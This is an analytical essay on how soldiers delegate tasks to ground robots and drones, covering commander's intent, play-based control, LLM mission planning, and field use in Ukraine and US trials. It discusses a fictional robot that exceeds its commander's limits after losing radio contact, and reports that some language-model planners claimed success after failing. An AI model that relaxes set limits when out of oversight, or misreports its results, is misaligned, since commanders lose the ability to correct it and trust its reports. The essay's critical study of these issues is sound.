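Suppose a squad leader wants one team to fire on a house while the rest of the squad crosses the street. If the leader sends the team to the garden wall and the wall gives no cover, the team has to ask what to do next while everybody waits. The leader could instead tell the team to stop anyone in the house from shooting until the rest of the squad is across, and to stay on the near side of the well because mortar shells will be landing beyond it. With that order, the team can use a ditch instead of the wall and can tell when its job is over.

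The second order conveys the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which holds that mission command is impossible without such a statement. The doctrine also makes initiative a duty, so a team that sits behind a useless wall waiting for new orders may be as much at fault as one that runs past the well. Disciplined initiative means acting independently to serve the intent while staying within its limits.

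In mission command, commanders state their intent and the risk they will accept, and subordinates choose the method. The approach goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, trace the US Army's renewed interest in it after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep pace with the fighting. An order that gives the purpose also remains useful when the radio fails or the leader is hit. However, mission command takes a lot of preparation. Jensen and Kwon describe the decision games, map exercises and rehearsals that give soldiers common reference points, so that a few words are enough in combat.

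Even with this preparation, people often misread their commander's intent. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports a simulation in which subordinate commanders matched their senior commander's intent in only 34 percent of situations. Some of the other responses may have been sensible, but people clearly misread orders sometimes, just as a robot might. The commanders who matched the intent first established where friendly and enemy forces were, then reread the written intent and spoke to neighbouring units before acting. A designer could require a robot to follow the same steps.

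### Agreed plays

A sports coach can call out the name of a play and rely on trained players to do the rest. Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes Playbook, software that he developed with Raja Parasuraman and others to let people direct robots in this way. In one prototype, for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft, it works as follows:

1. The operator picks a play, such as "airfield denial". The software already has a model of the play, which includes flying in, attacking and flying out.
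2. The operator fills in what the software cannot guess: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator can specify any part in more detail, for example by choosing a formation for the flight in, or leave it open.
4. A planning program completes the plan, or reports that it cannot, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel available.

The operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. Here they are with examples for a robot outside a house:

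| What the leader gives | Example | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find out whether anyone is on the ground floor | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Go in by the front door and check the rooms clockwise | Follow the plan whatever the result, or report that it cannot |
| A prohibition | Stay out of the east yard | Avoid it, or report that it cannot |
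| A stipulation | Send a picture from the foot of the stairs | Do it, or report that it cannot |
| A policy | Staying unheard matters more than speed | Choose whatever does best under the policy |

A policy covers situations that nobody foresaw, and Miller's version assigns numbers to good and bad outcomes. If being heard subtracts 10 points and each minute subtracts 1, the robot takes the quiet route unless it is more than ten minutes slower. The leader may not have meant that, so it helps to work through a few cases before using the numbers.

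Plays suit a small unit because soldiers can rehearse them and learn what the robot will do. They are less useful when something happens that no play covers. The aircraft prototype did not yet let users create new top-level plays, and it handled only plans and stipulations. Another difficulty is that four of the five duties in the table end with a report, which a robot cannot send if it has lost its radio link.

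The US military is still working on the basic problem of giving orders to many kinds of machine at once. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a competition launched in January 2026 for software that lets one operator assign tasks to uncrewed vehicles of different makes. The Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends.

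### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to go further and give the machine the commander's intent itself. They call this meaningful human command and propose it as a replacement for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand a system's use of force and be able to intervene. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows down machines that armies buy partly for their speed. Under their proposal, a human commander would set the purpose and limits, and the machine would decide how to carry out the mission.

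The machine may also break its mission into parts and pass them to other machines. This would save a platoon leader a lot of talking, but each handover could lose part of the intent. If a handover preserves the intent 95 percent of the time, three in a row preserve it only about 86 percent of the time.

The term "advance control directive" is older than this proposal. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, used it for a scheme modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before deploying an autonomous system, commanders would study its behaviour in simulation, slowing down a fast system or speeding up a slow one until people could follow its decisions. They would then write a directive setting out what the system may do and who is responsible for its actions.

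Devitt's commander thinks through the hard questions in advance, with expert advice and no time pressure, whereas the commander in Hepworth and colleagues' proposal may give the intent minutes before the mission, in the middle of a battle. The two ideas fit together fairly well, since a directive could set lasting limits on what a robot may do, and an order could then assign its task for the day.

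### Which principles a machine can follow

US Army doctrine lists seven principles of mission command. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assesses whether each can apply to machines. Viher (2020) summarises Bunker's reasons in a review for the Croatian journal *Strategos*. Hepworth and colleagues revised or confirmed Bunker's assessments of six principles and left out competence.

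| Principle | 2020 verdict | Reason for the 2020 verdict | 2026 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | A machine can grasp logic but not morality | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes |
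| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can perform a task effectively | Not assessed |

Bunker assumes that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use, because machines have no feelings and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. That assumption leads almost inevitably to the conclusion that machines cannot be trusted, however well they perform. Michael (2020), an Air Force major writing in the same month, is more favourable in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calling the same seven principles a wise approach to using autonomous weapons. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Bunker asks whether a machine can be a good subordinate, while Michael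 focuses more on how a commander should use one.

A robot cannot feel trust, but it can do without some of what trust provides. Human subordinates will stop taking risks unless they believe their commander will stand by them when a reasonable risk goes wrong. A robot doesn't need that reassurance because it has no career to protect. It can also allow for an unreliable leader by taking into account how often that leader gives a wrong order, as the robot does in Milli and colleagues' model.

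Answering "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous. A machine can estimate that a route carries a 12 percent chance of detection if it has good information about the enemy, which it often won't have. Deciding that a wounded soldier should face that chance is a separate judgment, and in Hepworth and colleagues' own example the commander makes it. Competence depends on the job. The robot in the Marine study was competent to locate incoming fire but not to choose cover.

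The four middle verdicts are the hardest to judge. According to Viher, Bunker argued that computers had outperformed people only in clearly defined settings such as chess, go and poker. That argument is weaker now that language models handle many kinds of loosely worded tasks. But a battlefield is harder still, because an enemy is trying to make the machine fail. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four verdicts to "yes", based partly on a story they wrote themselves. A story can show what a good robot subordinate would do, but its writers decide whether the robot succeeds. A verdict of "yes, within functional bounds" is also close to "partly".

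### A fictional evacuation

In the story, a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and bleeding. Anti-aircraft weapons in the area keep helicopters away, and a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the battle. The commander therefore turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes to the field hospital.

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
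|---|---|---|
| Across open ground | Fastest | Highest risk of detection, and may draw fire onto the rest of the unit |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Some protection from drones | Fallen branches and other debris may block it |
| Steep, narrow and well hidden | Lowest risk of detection | Slow, and may exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The commander chooses the second route and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. The robot must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limit. If deviating from the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander "with a recommendation". The robot repeats the main points back and sets off.

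The trail is unusually dry, and the robot detects that it is raising dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and sends a short message. The commander agrees with the decision. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The robot reports this but receives a warning that the message has not got through. It sends a second message saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is proceeding at once, and it takes the detour. The commander receives the news when the robot is partway round, notes that the robot has exceeded its risk threshold, and approves the detour anyway. The robot delivers the soldier to the hospital.

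### Initiative or a breach of the order

Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative. The commander wanted to save the soldier's life, keep the robot hidden and avoid delay. Waiting at the fallen tree would have served none of these aims well. The robot also had orders to notify the commander, and it tried twice. Most commanders would probably praise a corporal who tried to report the blocked track, got no answer and drove round the tree.

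It is also reasonable to call the detour a breach. A recommendation makes sense only if the commander can accept or reject it, and Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as "originally unapproved". The commander might have known that friendly artillery was about to fire on the detour. The commander's approval halfway through does not prove that the robot had permission at the start, and the commander might have judged the detour more harshly if the robot had driven into a minefield.

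The size of the breach depends on the length of the journey, which the story does not give. If the journey takes 40 minutes, the 5 percent limit is 2 minutes, and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds, which is 48 seconds over. Waiting even a minute for permission would have delayed the patient by more than that. But if the limit covers all delays, the earlier slowdown also counts, and the total delay is between 3 minutes 36 seconds and 4 minutes.

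The order does not specify whether separate delays are added together. It limits only delays caused by leaving the route, so the robot could have followed the planned track at half speed without breaking that condition. It also leaves unclear whether "notify" means "tell me and go" or "ask me and wait", which is the difference between levels 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It gives no instruction for a lost signal.

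The robot probably did the right thing on this occasion, because the patient was in danger and the extra delay was short. The general rule behind its behaviour is much harder to defend. In the story, losing contact lets the robot relax the limits the commander set, at a time when nobody can correct it.

### Settling the matter beforehand

The commander could have avoided the whole argument by stating how much delay is acceptable from all causes and what to do without a radio. For example:

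| Total added time | If the radio works | If the radio fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 percent | Continue and report | Continue and report when possible |
| 5 to 15 percent | Ask and wait for an answer | Try for 30 seconds, then continue if the detour stays inside the marked corridor |
| Over 15 percent, or any route outside the corridor | Ask and wait for an answer | Return to the last place with a signal and ask |

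Under these rules, the slowdown and the detour add 9 to 10 percent to the journey time. The 30-second wait adds a little over 1 percent to a 40-minute journey, so the total is well below 15 percent. If the detour lies inside the corridor, the robot is allowed to take it. A stricter commander could require the robot to turn back whenever it cannot get an answer, in which case taking the same detour would violate the order. Either order is better than leaving it unclear whether the robot may take the detour.

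Miller's other kinds of delegation help with the rest of the order. The goal is to get the patient to a surgeon, and the plan is to take the second route. A prohibition can keep the robot out of the area where artillery will be firing, which protects it even if it never receives a change to the fire plan. The commander's policy of putting concealment before speed needs more thought, because if the patient's blood pressure starts to fall, hurrying might save the patient but reveal the unit's position. Only the commander can decide how to weigh those lives, ideally before the robot leaves.

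A commander under fire has no time to dictate all this. A unit could agree on an evacuation play during training, with a standard rule for lost signals, and change only the route and the numbers on the day. This resembles what Devitt wants from a directive, but for a much smaller decision. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* similarly argues that commanders of human subordinates have a greater responsibility to give clear intent when communications are more likely to fail.

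### Turning speech into a robot's plan

Language models make it possible to give such an order in ordinary words. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a simulated military checkpoint with ground robots and drones. Someone types an order, and the system looks up the three most relevant rules and the robots' positions and battery levels. A language model uses this information to write a decision, which the system then checks against the rules. After the robots move, the system checks whether they went where they were supposed to.

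If someone orders every robot to the east gate, for instance, the system can find a rule that each gate must keep at least one robot, and avoid leaving the other gates unguarded. The best of the four small models tested had a 100 percent success rate and responded in 4.17 seconds. It ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, so a vehicle could plausibly carry the hardware and the system could keep working in a dead zone.

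The checks have two weaknesses. The same model writes and judges the decision, so it may miss its own mistakes. The software also chooses rules largely by how closely their wording resembles the order. "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" shares four of its five main words with a rule that a drone must continuously monitor the north gate checkpoint. It shares none with "no aircraft near the hospital", so the software may overlook that rule even when it applies.

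Other tests indicate how often the translation fails. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) reports 96 percent success from command to completed action, across 20 scenarios run ten times each. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100 percent for basic missions, 93 percent for basic missions that needed more advanced programming, and 87 percent for advanced missions. These results came from missions rewritten to fit a standard template, which should suit soldiers, who already learn to give orders in a fixed format.

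A wrong plan is usually worse than no plan, because an operator will notice if there is no plan. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a system using GPT-5 produced a runnable plan for 91.4 percent of missions, but the plan did what the person had asked in only 87.9 percent of missions. In 3.5 percent of missions, then, the plan would run but do the wrong thing. That is about one in every 26 plans produced. If such errors were unrelated, a platoon that carried out ten plans would have about a one in three chance of carrying out at least one wrong plan.

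Having the robot repeat the order back, as in the evacuation story, may not catch these errors. A language model can repeat the order perfectly and still write a plan that does something else. It would be safer to show the leader a map of the route the robot will take.

Some models were also poor at judging whether they had finished. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models as planners for a simulated robot. Most of them sometimes reported success after failing, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time it failed. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every task but took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request. On a 40-minute evacuation, the 5 percent allowance is two minutes, so a single 150-second answer would exceed it. Newer models are more capable, so these rates are probably out of date. A robot should still confirm with its sensors that the patient is at the hospital before it reports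 success.

### Enemies and unexpected detours

A blocked track followed by a loss of radio contact could easily be an ambush. An enemy who had learned how the robot behaves could fell the tree, jam the signal and wait beside the detour. An experienced driver might become suspicious, but a robot that treats the tree and the lost signal as separate problems will drive into the ambush. The rule that relaxes limits when contact fails makes this trick more effective, because jamming then gives the enemy some influence over where the robot goes. A fixed corridor limits that influence, and the commander could also order the robot to treat the two events together as a warning.

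An enemy can also exploit a machine that works as designed. In Viher's account of Bunker's argument, an opponent who is losing could provoke fast autonomous weapons into killing civilians, and so win support from people who had stayed out of the war.

Even without enemy interference, a robot that follows intent is harder to predict than one that follows instructions. Hepworth and colleagues accept that people may not be able to predict its actions in every case, and want designers to shape its choices through limits and preferences instead. This might satisfy the commander who gave the order, but another squad may see an unfamiliar vehicle coming out of the trees at night and shoot at it. Soldiers need to know which areas the robot will stay out of, though they can cope with not knowing how fast it will drive or which side of a tree it will pass.

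Soldiers may also misread the robot's choices. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. The platoon could easily conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant, like a dog. This misreading becomes a problem if someone relies on the vehicle to stay with the sergeant and it follows somebody else.

### Experience the robot does not share

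A sergeant who has served with a lieutenant for a year can often tell what "don't take too long" means, but a robot straight from the factory cannot. Jensen and Kwon accept that a soldier could give intent to a machine, but only if the two share a set of reference points. They want the US Army to record decisions from exercises and war games so that machines as well as people can learn from them.

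This would help with tactics more than with the habits of one particular lieutenant. The robot would still have to train with its own unit, as a working dog does with a new handler. Humans have the same problem. Replacement soldiers also arrive knowing nobody, and the human commanders in Shattuck and Woods's simulation missed the intent about two times in three despite their common training.

Leaders also have to be willing to let a robot use its initiative. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) argue in *From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army, that an army's culture strongly affects how it uses new technology. In 1940 the French army had tanks that were in many ways better than Germany's, but its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could attack effectively and stuck to defensive plans. Officers who doubt a robot's judgement might similarly buy an autonomous vehicle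 but have someone steer it.

Neads and colleagues, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, expect robots to affect mission command in "radically different ways". A culture that already delegates decisions to subordinates could make it easier to delegate them to machines. But a robot that sends live video to headquarters makes it tempting for a colonel to take over from the lieutenant. The study draws on interviews with 17 serving officers and one civilian expert. None of the officers ranked below major, so the study leaves out the sergeants and lieutenants who would give a small unit's robots most of their orders.

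## How initiative affects usefulness in combat and field trials

People drive nearly all the ground robots in Ukraine, so officers there seldom have to decide how much initiative to allow one. The robots are still very useful. In the United States, researchers and soldiers have tested self-driving vehicles, but so far only in demonstrations and exercises.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukrainian units completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in the first 11 months of 2026, or about 600 a day, according to the state news agency Укрінформ in *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026). Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to more than 30,000 in October, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. November set another record, with 31,769.

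The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports in *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026) that units log every mission in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and that specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, check the entries. The count is tied to a scheme that awards units points they can exchange for equipment, so units have a reason to record every trip, and perhaps to log one long trip as two. Some of the growth since January may also come from more units joining the scheme. But even if the true total were half as large, robots would still be doing this work every day on a large scale.

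National Guard units alone have used robots to deliver nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo, evacuate 499 service members and lay 143,000 mines and other obstacles, h.ua reports. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms of supplies on top of their own equipment, 6,200 tonnes comes to about 248,000 loads. Evacuating the 499 casualties with four litter bearers each would have taken about 2,000 individual journeys under fire. Trucks could have moved some of this, but they are easy targets. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line.

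### Who does the driving

RAND describes the ground robots in Ukraine as mostly still remotely operated. Their autonomy tends to help with a particular task, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, but not with driving. UNITED24 Media's *Russia floods front lines in Ukraine with 20 types of ground robots* quotes a report stating that "all machines used on the front remain remotely controlled." Borys Drozhak, a co-founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer RoverTech, calls the company's robots "avatars" because they are remotely controlled, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone*. By these descriptions, nearly all the robots are driven remotely, though an exact percentage is hard to find.

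On a typical supply run, people choose the load, the destination, the route and every turn, and the robot contributes no judgement. This is master-slave control in the broad sense. Ukraine's army, which is fighting for its survival, uses it about a thousand times a day, and this is the strongest evidence against the claim that master-slave control is finished.

The work suits remote driving. A dedicated driver does not have to divide attention between a robot and a firefight, as a squad leader does. A cart can often stop for a few seconds while the video catches up. The ground is also full of craters and wreckage, which a person watching video can interpret more easily than a cheap computer can. RAND points out that driving autonomously across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. Putting that computing power on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while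 putting it elsewhere leaves the robot dependent on a radio link, the weakness autonomy was supposed to fix.

If the enemy destroys a remotely driven robot, the driver survives, but RAND notes that these robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. A brigade can cope by forming separate crews of drivers, but a squad would have to give up one of its riflemen.

Ukraine's record shows that robots with no initiative can be worth having in very large numbers. It does not prove that remote driving is better than autonomy, because Ukrainian units have had few self-driving ground robots to compare it with. Ukraine's military wants to hand over more of the work to the robots when the technology allows.

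### Assaults without infantry

Ukrainian units have also attacked with robots alone. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of the National Guard sent dozens of ground robots and small drones against Russian positions north of Kharkiv. Some ground robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns while drones supported them from the air. The robots and drones destroyed the positions, and the surviving ground robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. Kateryna Bondar describes the attack in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

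In *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, an analysis for the US Army's training command, Boyer (2025) explains that Russian assault groups had been using the positions to support their own attacks. The brigade was defending against four Russian regiments and had already used ground robots and drones together in defence. The attack was therefore the next step for experienced crews. They coordinated the machines, all of which people steered remotely.

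In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade had retaken a position using only ground robots and drones, which he called a first in the war. The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026) describes remote-controlled robots as "assuming command over the battlefield", which is misleading because such robots do not command anything. RAND treats the capture as a milestone but expects robots to be most useful in support roles for the foreseeable future. One reason is that wheels and tracks limit where a robot can go, whereas an infantry soldier can climb, jump and wade to reach an enemy position.

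### Lost links, lost robots and adaptation

A remotely driven robot needs a working link to its operator for the whole trip. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but its length limits how far the robot can go, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. When either link fails, a robot with no initiative stops where it is, along with its cargo or patient.

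How much an army should spend on a computer that can bring a robot home after its link to the operator breaks depends on how the army loses its robots. Suppose a cart costs $20,000, and in 100 trips an army loses 20 carts to broken links and 20 to enemy fire, for a total of $800,000. A computer that brought home half of the stranded carts would reduce the losses to 30 carts, so it would pay for itself only if it added less than about $6,700 to the price of each cart. If broken links caused all 40 losses, the same computer would be worth up to $20,000 a cart. The army could justify spending far more if a cart were carrying a wounded soldier.

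The computer might not need to do much. A cart that could reverse along its own tracks until the signal returned would avoid some of these losses without choosing a new route. A commander could easily predict the cart's movement, although an enemy might too.

Reported losses are hard to interpret. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The counts must cover different things, since one year's losses cannot exceed the total. Neither count includes how many robots Russia sent out, so they can't be used to calculate a loss rate. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, a unit that depends on robots still needs people who can do the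 job without them.

Soldiers have adapted partly by changing the ground instead of the robot. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation expects that trenches will have to be wider, smoother and better covered from above so that ground robots can move through them safely. Smoother trenches are easier for both human drivers and computers to navigate, so this work would still be useful if the army later bought self-driving robots. The Russians are also adapting, and are developing ground robots that can carry and launch small attack drones.

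### Letting the machine fly the last stretch

The best-known figures on delegating control in the war in Ukraine come from aerial drones. Ukrainian pilots steer small attack drones through a video link, which tends to fail close to the target because the enemy puts many of its jammers there. Some of the interference comes from Ukraine's own jammers. Pilots also face delays of two to three seconds, which make a moving target very hard to hit.

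With the systems that CSIS describes, the pilot flies to the area, finds the target and confirms it. The machine then flies the final approach, continuing alone if the link has failed, though the pilot can make small corrections if it still works. According to Bondar, this raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She also gives separate estimates for pilots flying by hand, which can be used to calculate the average number of drones needed per success.

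| Who flies the last stretch | Success rate | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot, on most missions | 10–15% | About 7 to 10 |
| A highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| The machine | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

These results fit Bondar's report that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The gain depends heavily on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise be flying. The success rate rises at least fourfold for most pilots but may not double for the best ones. Autonomy also makes training much shorter. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, so a small unit would not need to find and keep an expert pilot.

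The figures are less reliable than they look. Bondar collected them in dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone operators and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Nobody had the same crews attack similar targets with and without the technology. Crews may have saved their better drones for clearer targets, which would exaggerate the benefit. Operators also count a strike as a success if it lands within what they consider a reasonable distance of the target. The technology still very likely improves results, because it takes over when a pilot would lose control anyway.

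Few units had such drones when Bondar did her research. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* was similarly cautious in June 2025, although both sides had been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023.

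The machine's initiative is also very narrow, since a person has already chosen the target and the machine only has to reach it. Once the link is lost, nobody can call it back, so it resembles the platoon's homing missile more than a partner. Its success does not show that ground robots should choose their own targets, or even that they can drive themselves.

Driving is harder than flying in one respect, because the ground has many more obstacles than the air near a target. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* gives rough terrain and obstacles as part of the reason the Pentagon has found ground robots harder to bring into service than aerial or naval ones. In early 2025, Bondar found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground.

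### Driverless vehicles in the RACER programme

American researchers have spent more time on this problem. From 2021, DARPA's RACER programme developed software that lets a vehicle with suitable sensors drive itself off-road without GPS or a map of the route. The software predicts the terrain ahead and drives more cautiously when its predictions are uncertain. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares this to a person driving on a country road, who expects the road to continue beyond the top of a hill but slows down on seeing traffic cones. Engineers can retrain the software for new terrain in about a day, which used to take weeks.

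Soldiers used RACER vehicles twice in the autumn of 2025. In October the 36th Engineer Brigade took a heavy one to a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, where it helped clear a lane through a minefield for troops. Janes reports that soldiers had been rehearsing since the start of the month and that the vehicle had only recently become able to tow a trailer. The soldiers decided what to breach, and the vehicle drove itself. Because they had rehearsed the operation for weeks, the vehicle was closer to carrying out an agreed plan than to working out what to do.

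In November, soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, who play the enemy in exercises at the National Training Center in California, sent lighter RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. This was a harder test because their opponents were trying to win. Stuart Young, who ran the programme, said a robot could now do work that sends human scouts 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. The regiment had never had this capability, and one of its sergeants said the system was working very well for what they needed.

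A remote driver would need a working link throughout such a trip. Even at 25 miles an hour, the top speed that Army Technology reports from an earlier RACER experiment, 15 kilometres takes over 22 minutes each way. A vehicle that drives itself needs a link only to receive its task and send back what it finds. Long drives over open country therefore seem to be among the tasks that a small unit would most clearly gain from delegating.

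The size of the gain is harder to judge. DARPA says that the vehicles navigated complex terrain without human intervention, but it doesn't say how many operators were involved or how many failures occurred, and it doesn't compare the vehicles with human scouts. DARPA was also reporting on its own programme, in an article that invites private investors to take up the technology.

The earlier experiment included more than 55 driverless runs of about 4 to 11 miles, with little human interaction. Even if 55 runs had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one run in 19. If Ukraine's missions in November had failed at that rate, almost 1,700 would have failed that month. An army would need a far longer record before it could assure a platoon that its water would arrive.

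### Fort Bragg and Fort Knox

In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested ways to get through obstacles under enemy fire. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the trial, Project Sandhills 2.0, combined autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms and mine detectors. Soldiers planned routes for small drones and flew them. A turret for shooting down enemy drones needed a person's authorisation to fire.

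The trial mainly produced feedback from the participating soldiers and companies, which is useful for designing equipment but does not measure how much the machines' initiative helped. Because so many kinds of equipment worked on the same obstacle, it would also be hard to tell how much each one contributed. The Army has chosen four companies to build prototypes for a separate breaching programme and plans to assess the prototypes with a unit in early 2027.

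Oliverio also says that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough autonomous systems doing enough different jobs. This may be true of a brigade, which has thousands of people, but a squad leader could attend to far fewer systems.

On 15 October, DARPA tested how one person might use several robots at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four RACER vehicles. At first only one moved, driving halfway up a hill before it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others came forward to support it, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away. US European Command had requested the test to learn whether such vehicles could look for the enemy ahead of its troops.

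The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), adds that a single operator received a satellite image of the simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. The robots did all the moving and detecting themselves but could not fire until a person told them to. Tom's Hardware quotes DARPA as saying that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The vehicles were therefore near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for driving and near the bottom for attacking.

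The test did not really measure fan-out, because most of the vehicles waited while the first one searched, and the operator had no squad to lead. DARPA planned another test for December to find out what soldiers thought of the system.

### The last tactical mile

The American programme closest to the needs of a small infantry unit is Infantry Last Tactical Mile, which covers the dangerous stretch between support units and the front line. In August 2026 the Army chose six companies to build robots for it. According to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026), the robots will carry supplies, evacuate casualties and extend the unit's communications network. They will work under "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control", so soldiers should not have to keep them in view.

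Each company will deliver four prototypes, 24 in all, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. An Army unit will test them in early 2027, and its feedback will help the Army decide whether to put any into production. Until then, the contracts are evidence of what the Army wants but don't show whether the prototypes work.

The jobs are almost the same as those that Ukrainian drivers already do by remote control, so the Army could make the comparison that is missing from Ukraine by sending driven and self-driving carts over the same ground with the same jamming. A useful test would have to count the people involved as well as the deliveries, because carts that deliver equally well can need very different amounts of help. If a cart drives itself for an hour and needs a soldier's help three times for two minutes each, it takes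 up 10 percent of the soldier's time. If it needs help 12 times, it takes up 40 percent, and the soldier can do little else in the gaps.

### Driving and tactical judgement

The cases differ in how much people delegated and how much anyone measured. In the table, "no figure" means the accounts of the case give no number.

| Case | What people decided | What the machine decided | Operators | Interventions | Result |
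|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian supply and evacuation, 2026 | Load, destination, route, every turn | Almost nothing | Probably one driver per moving robot | Constant steering | 203,019 missions in 11 months |
| Ukrainian assault, December 2024 | Targets, movement, fire | Almost nothing | No figure | Constant steering | Destroyed Russian positions |
| Ukrainian assault, summer 2025 | Approach, attack, when to hold back | Almost nothing | No figure | Constant steering | Two Russian soldiers surrendered |
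| Drones that fly the last stretch | Target and moment of handover | Final approach | One pilot per drone | Small corrections if the link holds | 70–80% success, against 10–20% by hand |
| RACER breaching, October 2025 | What to breach and when | Driving | No figure | No figure | Soldiers demonstrated the method |
| RACER reconnaissance, November 2025 | Scouting task | Route and driving | No figure | No figure | Gave the regiment a new capability |
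| Fort Bragg, August 2026 | Drone routes, whether the turret fired | Some driving and flying | No figure | No figure | Feedback for later designs |
| Fort Knox, October 2026 | Task, any attack | Driving, detection, stopping | One for four vehicles | At least one, to approve the strike | Simulated strike hit its target |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Supply and evacuation tasks | Driving, if the prototypes work | To be tested | To be tested | Assessment due in early 2027 |

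Nearly all of the delegated decisions are about driving or flying, such as steering round a ditch on the way to a ridge. Deciding to stop just below the ridge, because an enemy on the other side would see the vehicle against the sky, takes tactical judgement, as does deciding that the ridge is no longer worth reaching. A robot that is excellent at avoiding ditches can still lack this judgement and expose itself whenever it climbs a hill.

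The Fort Knox vehicle showed a little initiative by stopping on its own when it detected a possible target, which gave the operator time to look. But a simple rule is enough to produce this behavior, and it would be a bad rule if it made the vehicle stop in full view of the enemy. It is unclear whether the operator sent the two supporting vehicles forward or they moved up by themselves. If they moved up by themselves, they made a small tactical decision, though in a rehearsed demonstration with no enemy trying to trick them.

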